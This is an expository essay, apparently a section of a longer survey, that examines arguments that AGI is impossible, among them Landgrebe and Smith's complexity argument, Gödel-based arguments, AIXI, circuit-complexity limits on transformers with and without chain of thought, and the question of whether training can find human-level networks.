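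Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee the system will work, but that does not mean it will fail, and people have no guarantee either. They answer that people respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. Simon doubts that people cope so well. Hurricanes and stock market crashes are complex in the full sense, and individuals handle them badly. The best tools for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If rough approximations are good enough for people, a machine could use them too.

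#### Does an AGI have to copy the brain?

One common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, so a computer can do whatever a brain does. They answer that such a simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could obtain. This is a good objection to simulating a particular brain particle by particle, but AGI developers aren't trying to do that.

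Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes reproducing what a system does from reproducing how it does it. AGI requires only reproducing what the system does. Simon similarly distinguishes one hurricane from hurricanes in general. Meteorologists can build a model that behaves like a hurricane, even though nobody can predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land. Likewise, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't have to duplicate any particular person.

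Rapaport also attacks the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing like the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. They survey known methods, find them inadequate, and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no breakthrough will come. This supports the claim that nobody knows how to build an AGI much better than the claim that nobody ever could. Their comparison with perpetual motion fails because a perpetual motion machine would break established laws of physics, and they identify no law that an AGI would break.

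Rapaport reads them as demanding a perfect model, which is a little unfair. According to Simon, they ask only for predictions accurate enough for the task. But then the task determines how good the model must be, and engineers have to find out by trying.

#### Fitting behaviour without a theory of the brain

The argument underrates the way deep learning builds models. A language model is a mathematical model of the text that people produce, and its makers need no equations for the brains that produced the text. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such systems are partial models of complex systems, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare a partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather. Forecasts are useful although the atmosphere is chaotic and nobody can model all of it. The impossibility of a perfect emulation of the mind doesn't settle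 how complete an emulation AGI would need.

The first edition of their book made bolder claims about language. It said that mastery of language was both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to give replies that suit any given conversation as a whole. The claim about data now looks much too strong, because language models hold long conversations on almost any subject, although neither models nor people reply well every time.

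Landgrebe and Smith now put less weight on such successes because test scores can mislead. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found flaws in 59.4%. Several companies' models could also recall some of the published solutions. Recall inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests can't prove their thesis. They predict that machines will fail tests made of constantly renewed, unseen material because they cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against that prediction, although the test's unfamiliar environments are designed puzzles, far tidier than a workplace or a family.

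### Spiking neurons

A narrower argument is that AGI needs new mathematics if general intelligence depends on biologically realistic neurons, because backpropagation can't train them. Deep learning uses backpropagation to compute gradients, working backwards from the loss through each layer. This requires functions with usable slopes, but biological neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, which have none. *We don't have the mathematics to be able to build real artificial general intelligence* (Tanglao, 2025) reproduces part of an essay in which Django Beatty argues along these lines.

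The difficulty with the slope is real. Let U be the voltage across a neuron's membrane and θ its firing threshold, and let S be 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of an input weight w on the loss L as

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂S × ∂S/∂U × ∂U/∂w

S is flat except at the threshold, where it jumps. The middle factor is therefore infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so the gradient provides no useful information about how to change w.

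Engineers get around this with a surrogate gradient. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example. The network fires real spikes when it computes its output, but during the backward pass the program replaces the jump with a smooth curve, such as

σ(k(U − θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The curve's slope is kσ(1 − σ). With θ = 1 and k = 10, the slope is about 2 for a neuron at U = 0.9 and about 0.0005 for one at U = 0. A neuron that nearly fired therefore gets a much larger correction than one far from its threshold. Spikes still affect learning, because a weight changes only if the neuron feeding it has fired.

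Other methods avoid the invented slope. One adjusts the timing of spikes, which does have a gradient. Another makes firing random, with a probability that rises smoothly with voltage. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) connects surrogate gradients to methods for neurons that fire randomly. According to the paper, surrogates had previously worked well in practice but lacked a theoretical foundation.

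Spiking networks can be trained. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes some that performed about as well as LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports stable training of a language model with 76 billion parameters, which turns its internal signals into whole numbers of spikes. This result is weaker evidence about biology than the model's size suggests because, according to *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the developers converted existing language models and mainly aimed for efficiency on long inputs. Nobody has shown that spikes make a language model more intelligent.

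Beatty's broader complaint still holds, because nobody has the mathematics to describe everything real neurons do. Spikes are a small part of it. Neurons' branches process signals before combining them, and each synapse contains more than a thousand kinds of protein. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, with 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, took 1.4 petabytes, or about 25 gigabytes per cell, and it is only a still image.

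But the amount of detail in a brain doesn't show how much of that detail intelligence needs. Much of the machinery in a neuron keeps the cell alive, which a chip doesn't have to do. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." To support the argument, someone would have to find a task that people can do because of some biological detail, and show that networks without that detail cannot learn the task by other means.

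#### Turing's Wager

Turing made a related point in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. An observer who saw one reply every two seconds for a thousand years would cover only about one in 600,000 of the possible inputs.

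Later writers named this "Turing's Wager" and used it to argue that nobody could work out a detailed model of the brain in a reasonable time. They reasoned that if a thousand years is too short for a tiny program, it is hardly enough for a brain. Turing, however, was answering people who said that human behaviour cannot be a machine's because it follows no complete set of rules. His program followed strict rules that no observer could find, so failing to find rules doesn't show that there are none. Later in the paper he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, which avoids the need to decipher an adult mind.

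Training avoids part of the wager because it only has to find a set of weights that produces similar behaviour, and many different programs can do that. But if human behaviour were as patternless from the outside as Turing's program, no amount of text would let a network predict what people write next. The steady fall in prediction error shows that text has a great deal of structure that training can find. This is less certain for human behaviour as a whole, because much of human thought leaves no written record.

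### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in 1989 and 1994) argued from mathematical logic that no computer can match a human mathematician. Their argument depends on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Lucas–Penrose argument runs:

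1. If a mathematician's mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly what she can prove.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So her mind is not F, and since F could be any such system, her mind is not a machine.

Gödel established the second premise by assigning numbers to statements and proofs, so that arithmetic could describe what F proves. He then constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove, by ordinary arithmetic, that G has a proof in F, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true.

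The standard objection is to the third premise. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can also prove that conditional. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So the argument works only if the mathematician can establish that her own reasoning is consistent, and nobody has shown that people can do this. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege published axioms that he thought certain, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they were inconsistent.

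Penrose replied that such errors are slips that mathematicians recognise once somebody points them out, and that F should stand only for what they accept as beyond doubt. But Frege had accepted his axioms too. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the weaker conclusion that a mind may be a machine that can't both know its own program and know that the program is sound. A computer could be in the same position. It could also adopt F's consistency as a new axiom, as a mathematician might, and then prove G. The enlarged system would have a new unprovable sentence, and the process would repeat without end for both the computer and the mathematician.

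Turing replied that Gödel's theorem applies only to a machine that makes no mistakes, and that infallibility is "not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*). That paper rejects his reply because a machine that makes random errors still cannot compute anything uncomputable. This is true, but his reply doesn't depend on errors adding computing power. A machine that may be wrong, such as a language model, can assert a sentence it hasn't proved, just as people do. The computer running the model follows exact rules, but the statements the model writes need not be consistent with one another, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit which true sentences it may write.

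The theorem does limit certainty. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility theorems, including Gödel's and Turing's, and concludes that such results rule out complete guarantees of a system's security. The paper assumes from the beginning that intelligent behaviour is computable. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would only show that people can settle some mathematical sentences that a given machine cannot. They would need a further argument to connect this with everyday abilities such as planning or remembering, which make up most of what AGI requires. Penrose's version also requires the brain to use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any.

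### A theory of intelligence

The fourth version is an engineering argument that people can't deliberately build something they don't understand. Since nobody has a theory of intelligence, or even of why deep learning works, the argument goes, nobody will be able to build AGI. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) claims that AGI cannot emerge from present neural networks at any scale, and that predictions of it fail because researchers misunderstand what intelligence requires. Bui calls networks static function approximators that can't restructure themselves. Like Yuan Cao's similar objection, this applies to models with frozen weights but not to networks that keep learning.

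#### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

At least one exact theory of ideal intelligence already exists. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights, assuming it will choose later actions the same way.

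Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. An agent scores highly by doing well in many environments, with simple ones counting most. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

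No computer can run AIXI, because running it would require determining which programs eventually reproduce its experience and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can decide that. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 300 bits, the length of about 38 characters of text, 2^l is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

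So perfect intelligence in this sense is out of reach for both people and machines, but AGI requires only human-level intelligence. Similarly, perfect chess takes far more computation than anyone has, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without playing perfectly. AIXI shows that intelligence can be defined precisely, but also that such a definition may be of little help to an engineer. The definition also leaves open which programming language to use when measuring the length of programs, which affects their weights. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice can make AIXI behave badly indefinitely.

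#### What deep-learning theory explains

A theory of how networks learn would be more useful, and parts of one exist. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers are assembling a "learning mechanics", comparable to the branches of physics that deal with motion. They point out that anyone who trains a network can record every weight and gradient. Training is still hard to explain because billions of weights interact with each other and with data that nobody can describe simply.

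Theorists can fully solve some simplified networks. One kind has layers that only multiply their inputs by weights, with no non-linear step between them. With suitable starting weights, such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Very wide networks are easier to analyse because the behaviour of individual neurons averages out. In one version of the limit as width approaches infinity, the mathematics becomes almost as simple as fitting a straight line, but the network's internal features hardly change during training. Theories built on that version often overestimate how much data real networks need, because real networks learn new features.

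Theory also helps to explain some measurements on realistic networks. Suppose that the loss near its minimum has the shape ½λw², where λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η turns w into

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature λ must stay below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step halves the error and reverses its sign, and at 25 each step makes it 50% larger. When researchers train on all the data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists have a good explanation for why it stops there, but not yet for why it rises in realistic networks.

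Results like these have some practical uses, such as helping engineers carry settings over from a small model to a large one. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in day-to-day practice and that developers found most of their methods by trial and error. No one can reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law in advance from the data and the network's design. The theory mostly describes coarse quantities such as the loss, and developers cannot use it to predict which abilities a larger model will gain or whether some ability will always be missing.

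#### Building before understanding

Engineers have often succeeded without such knowledge. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines, which came before thermodynamics, and aircraft, which developed through trial and error and helped motivate aerodynamic theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824. Surrogate gradients are a small, recent example. Evolution also produced human intelligence with no theory at all, although it took hundreds of millions of years.

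These cases show that engineers don't always need a theory first, but they were chosen because they worked. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without a sound theory, and they never made gold from lead because no chemical process can do it. Nobody could have built the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, by tinkering without the physics. Trial and error works best when each attempt is affordable and the result is easy to measure. Mine owners could compare how much water an engine pumped for each bushel of coal. AI developers can measure loss and test scores almost as directly, but they have no agreed measure of general intelligence.

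Carnot's theory also gave engineers an upper limit on efficiency. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work. With steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is about 21%, however well the engine is built. Deep learning has no comparable formula for general ability. Developers can keep improving their models without one, but neither they nor their critics can calculate where the improvements will end.

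## Are there problems that a transformer cannot compute?

Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute before it generates any text. These proofs are the most exact form of the expressivity objection. The limits hold for any weights, so no amount of training data can remove them. How much they matter for AGI depends on what the model can compute once it starts generating text.

### Why one pass is a short computation

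The largest K2-Horizon model passes its input through the same 61 layers whether the input is ten tokens or 500,000. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. If a calculation has 10,000 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, a single pass has too few layers to finish it unless a shortcut reduces the number of sequential steps.

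Complexity theorists model such computations with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates, without loops, that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so the depth measures how long the circuit takes. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

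The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such families can solve with gates that take any number of inputs, when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the size grows only polynomially. These circuits are bad at counting. Researchers proved in the 1980s that no such family can tell, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1. The larger class TC⁰ adds a majority gate, which computes this in one step. TC⁰ also includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers and sorting a list.

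### The theorem and its proof

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can recognise only languages in TC⁰, if it stores numbers with a precision proportional to log n bits for an input of n tokens. A language here is any set of strings, such as all correct multiplications, and a model recognises it by correctly deciding whether each string is in the set.

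For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and the theorem allows the bits of precision to be any fixed multiple of that. A number with this many bits can point to any position in the input but can't hold the whole input, so the model has to spread its work across positions. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can assumed unlimited precision, which no chip has. If the precision doesn't grow with the input, the limit drops to AC⁰, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

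The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit, and it relies mostly on lookup tables. A function of c log₂ n bits has only

2^(c log₂ n) = n^c

possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a table with one row for each. One gate per row checks whether the input matches that row, and one gate per output bit collects the rows that turn the bit on. Together with the NOT gates, this takes a depth of 3, however complicated the function is.

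An attention score depends on the contents of two positions, or 2c log₂ n bits. With 1,000 tokens and c = 1, that is about 20 bits, so the table has about a million rows. The circuit looks up the scores for all pairs of positions at once, at depth 3. It then adds up the n scores for each position so that it can rescale them, which is where it needs majority gates. Let s be the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers, which stays constant as n grows. Another table multiplies each position's content by its rescaled score (depth 3), another addition combines the results (depth s), and a last table applies the rest of the layer (depth 3). Encoding the input takes a further 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

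3 + (9 + 2s)d

The input length n doesn't appear in this formula. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

The proof also shows that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length. Without that condition the class would be unrealistic, because each input length could have its own unrelated circuit with the answers built in, even answers to the halting problem.

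### Five objects and a long series of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Swapping the first and second places gives B A C D E, then swapping the second and third gives B C A D E, then swapping the first and second again gives C B A D E. If the swap of the second and third places happens first instead, the same three swaps give A C B D E. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to find the final order.

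A person would follow the cups one swap at a time, which takes n steps for n swaps. A faster method combines each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, handling all the pairs at the same time. The next round combines those results in pairs, and this repeats until one rearrangement remains. For 1,000 swaps this takes ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general it takes about log₂ n rounds, which is far fewer than n but still grows with the input.

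The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth proportional to log n, using gates with a limited number of inputs. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if a constant-depth circuit with majority gates could do it, every problem in NC¹ would be in TC⁰. With four objects or fewer, the order of the rearrangements can still matter, but the task breaks down into a few rounds of counting, which TC⁰ circuits can do.

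If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer can track the cups through sequences of swaps of every length in a single pass. The theorem is about exact answers on long inputs, so a particular model may track 50 swaps perfectly and still fail at 5,000.

### The assumption behind the example

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because P contains NC¹. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even this weaker statement as open in August 2026.

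AI systems have since settled many old questions in this field. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, some of them in complexity theory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought a solution to P versus NP any closer. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

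The assumption was therefore still unproved in early December 2026, and experts disagree about how long such questions will stay open. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. Fortnow does not expect people or machines to find one in his lifetime, and argued in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no good approach exists. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹, though its methods might help.

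If the assumption were false, some constant-depth circuit could track the cups, so transformers would be more capable than theorists now believe. That could weaken the objection to scaling but not strengthen it.

### How written steps move the limit

The theorem no longer applies once a model reads its own output. With a chain of thought, the model can write the order of the cups after every swap. There are only 120 possible orders, so each could have its own token. Finding the next order takes only a small lookup from the last order and the next swap, which fits easily into one pass. A thousand swaps take a thousand passes, so the number of steps now grows with the input.

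How much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on the chain's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out most of the levels in the table, where n is the input length.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Sorting a list |
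| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | Sorting a list |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine solves in about n steps, and possibly more | Tracking the five cups |
| About n² | Everything a Turing machine solves in about n² steps, and possibly more | Finding whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Working out the output of any given circuit |
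| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can compute | Running any program |

The second row may seem surprising, since ten extra passes look like ten times the depth. But a short chain can take only a limited number of forms. If a model writes log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of possible chains is

V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V)

which is polynomial in n. A circuit of constant depth can therefore test all of them at the same time. For each possible chain, it checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point, and then it reads the answer from the only chain that passes. With two tokens in the vocabulary and an input of 1,000, there are only about 1,000 chains to check. Once chains grow faster than log n, there are too many to test this way.

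With a polynomially long chain, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. It can imitate any computation in P, and it cannot go beyond P because an ordinary computer can carry out t passes in roughly t² + n² steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits, showing that a chain of T tokens can reproduce a circuit with T gates even if the model's arithmetic has only a constant number of bits.

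A transformer cannot solve problems outside P with a chain of thought of polynomial length. If P ≠ NP, these problems include always finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Ordinary computers cannot solve them in polynomial time either.

### Tokens in place of a tape

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small table of rules. At each step, the rules specify what to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head.

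A transformer has no tape, and it can't change text that it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have it write a record of changes. Each token gives the machine's new state, the symbol it has just written and the direction in which the head moved. The full tape never appears anywhere, but the model can work out any cell from the record, much as a shop can work out its stock from a list of deliveries and sales. For each new step, the model

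1. adds up all past moves to find which cell the head is on now,
2. finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was on that cell, and
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Attention can perform all three operations, but it computes averages, not sums. If the head is on cell 3 after 10 steps, averaging the moves gives 3/10. After 25 steps, the same cell gives 3/25, so the two records don't match. To fix this, the proof's construction stores a second number, 1/10 or 1/25, and rescales each pair to a standard length. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/25, 1/25) both point in the direction (3, 1), so they are identical after rescaling. Their match score is exactly 1, and the score for any other cell is lower.

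The margin can be tiny. For cells 3 and 4 the score is 0.997, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, too close for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to distinguish from 1. The proof assumes precision that grows with the length of the computation and idealised attention that always picks the highest score. It shows that suitable weights exist in such a model, but reveals little about how a real transformer keeps track of its work. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the usual softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions, can also simulate any Turing machine, given precision proportional to log n and an unlimited chain.

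### Adding layers as the input grows

The pairing shortcut for the cups suggests another way past the limit, which is to let the number of layers grow slowly with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough to track the cups through n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up. A thousand swaps need 45 layers. A network with 61 layers, like the largest K2-Horizon model, could in principle handle 16,384 swaps in one pass, although nothing guarantees that a trained model of that size does.

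A similar proof covers the problem of finding whether a route connects two points in a network. In each round, the model doubles the length of the routes it can detect, because a route of up to eight links exists whenever two routes of up to four links meet in the middle. By the proof's formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 points. But the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points. For 128 points that is about 2.1 million tokens, four times as many as K2-Horizon can take in, so K2-Horizon would run out of room for tokens before it ran out of layers.

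A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can increase its depth for longer inputs without new weights. About log n repetitions are enough to track the cups, while a chain of about log n written tokens stays in TC⁰. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can also do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought does in the same number of steps. However, a polynomially long chain can solve every problem in P, and most theorists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved with a depth that grows only as a power of log n.

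Merrill and Sabharwal also tested the prediction by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series of rearrangements of five objects. For each network they recorded the longest series, n, on which it was still at least 95% accurate. The results closely followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the length took about five more layers, and 24 layers were enough for about 310 rearrangements. Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, six layers would need a width of nearly 700 trillion to match what 24 layers did with a width of 512. On tasks like this one, a developer who enlarges a model by making it wider gains almost nothing.

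### What the limits mean for AGI

People face a similar limit. Nobody can glance at a list of 1,000 swaps and name the final order of the cups, but a person with a pencil and enough time can work it out. The definition of AGI compares systems with people who are free to take their time, so a limit on instant answers doesn't rule out AGI. The systems in use in 2026 can also write out the steps, or write and run a short program that loops through them.

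Chain of thought also avoids much of the trade-off between parallel training and long serial computation described in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. When the training text already contains the written steps, the model can learn from all positions at once, and it has to work one step at a time only when generating its own text. Reinforcement learning benefits less, because the model has to generate each attempt token by token before it can be scored.

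The theorems are more useful as a guide to how much time and computation a task needs. If a task requires a long series of dependent steps, the model has to generate tokens to work through them. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many attention comparisons.

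Running many copies of a model in parallel doesn't shorten a serial task. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the model must say which of two targets is connected to a starting point. It proves that a single chain of thought of polynomial length can always solve the problem, but that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. In a simplified model where each step looks up one point's neighbours, and the network is two separate paths of 100 links, 99 look-ups always find the answer, while 49 or fewer give exactly 50% accuracy. A team of agents therefore gains on serial problems only if its members build on one another's results.

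Experiments suggest that transformers use the steps they write to reach the answer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on series of rearrangements of five objects. With a chain of thought, the models were always right at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the chain before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Theory predicts this result for long series because, on the same unproved assumption, no fixed number of passes can beat guessing on that task.

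He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. These results are weaker evidence about the theorems, because nobody knows the best score a single pass could reach on those problems, and a model that has learned to answer after a long chain may do badly without one for other reasons.

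No training method can get a single pass beyond TC⁰, because the limit covers every possible setting of the weights. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, because the researchers chose the weights by hand. They also assumed that every written step is correct. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent finds suitable weights in a one-layer transformer for the task of tracking five objects. No comparable proof exists for behaviour as varied as a person's.

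## Can training find human-level behaviour in feasible time?

Developers don't know in advance what a model's weights should be, so they have to find them by training. Some critics think this search is hopeless for human-level behaviour, and in 2024 a group of cognitive and computer scientists published what they regard as a proof.

### A good network can exist and still be hard to find

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. With enough neurons, a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy.

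With one input, a neuron with a very large weight acts as a step, switching from 0 to 1 at a point that its settings determine. Steps of different heights add up to a staircase, and narrower stairs follow a curve more closely. Suppose the curve's slope is never steeper than 1, and the network must be accurate to within 0.01 for inputs between 0 and 1. Stairs 0.02 wide achieve this, so about 50 neurons are enough. With 100 inputs, a grid with 50 divisions along each input has 50¹⁰⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷⁰. Real networks need far fewer neurons because useful functions have structure that a grid ignores. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of feasible size exists, or that gradient descent would find it.

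In 2022 the mathematicians Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen studied standard problems in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from a small number of measurements. They proved that for some of these problems an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can compute it from training data, however long it runs.

A small example shows how this can happen. The task is to find numbers x and y that satisfy ax + by = 1 and make |x| + |y| as small as possible, where a and b are positive and close to 1. The answer is x = 1/a and y = 0 if a is larger than b, and x = 0 and y = 1/b if b is larger. An algorithm can read any finite number of digits of a and b before it answers. If both numbers are exactly 1, the digits it reads will match, but later digits could still make either number larger. Any answer it gives will therefore be badly wrong for some a and b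 with those same digits.

Whether training is feasible can depend heavily on the accuracy required. Colbrook and colleagues showed that for any whole number K above 2, there are problems on which no training algorithm can reliably get K digits right. On the same problems, getting K − 1 digits right is possible but can take an unlimited amount of data, while K − 2 digits take only a few examples. Nobody has shown that the abilities used to define AGI resemble these problems.

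Gradient descent can also fail where another method succeeds. One example is learning to label strings of 100 bits. Some of the positions are secretly chosen, and a string's label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. A computer can treat each labelled string as an equation and solve for the chosen positions using slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent has difficulty because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices and their labels are statistically unrelated. Averaged over all the choices, the part of the gradient that depends on which positions were chosen is only about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, of the gradient's typical size. The random variation in an average over M examples is about 1/√M, so a developer would need some 10³⁰ examples to detect that part. *The subset parity learning problem* points out that this kind of barrier does not depend on whether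 P equals NP.

Including intermediate steps in the training data can remove the barrier. If each example also shows the running result after every bit, each step depends on at most two bits, and gradient descent can learn it. The success of training therefore depends on the method and the form of the data as well as on the function being learned.

### Averages over all possible problems

According to the version of the no-free-lunch theorem that Brcic and Yampolskiy give, all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. This seems at first to rule out a general learning method.

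For example, let the inputs be strings of three bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. There are 8 inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. A learner sees five of the labels and guesses the other three. Eight labellings fit what it has seen, one for each combination of the three missing labels. Even if the learner looks for patterns in the five known labels, its guesses will be right half the time on average across these eight labellings, no better than tossing a coin.

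The same would be true of a person. The average is poor because nearly all the problems in it have no pattern. For 20-bit inputs, a complete list of labels is 1,048,576 bits long. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2^48,576 has a description at least 5% shorter than the list.

Problems that people care about usually have patterns. Sentences follow grammar, and tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's. A method does well on such problems if its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference among the patterns that fit the data, favours the right kind. The same bias makes it worse on patternless problems, which nobody needs to solve. The theorem rules out a method that is best for everything without limiting how well a method can learn the problems that occur.

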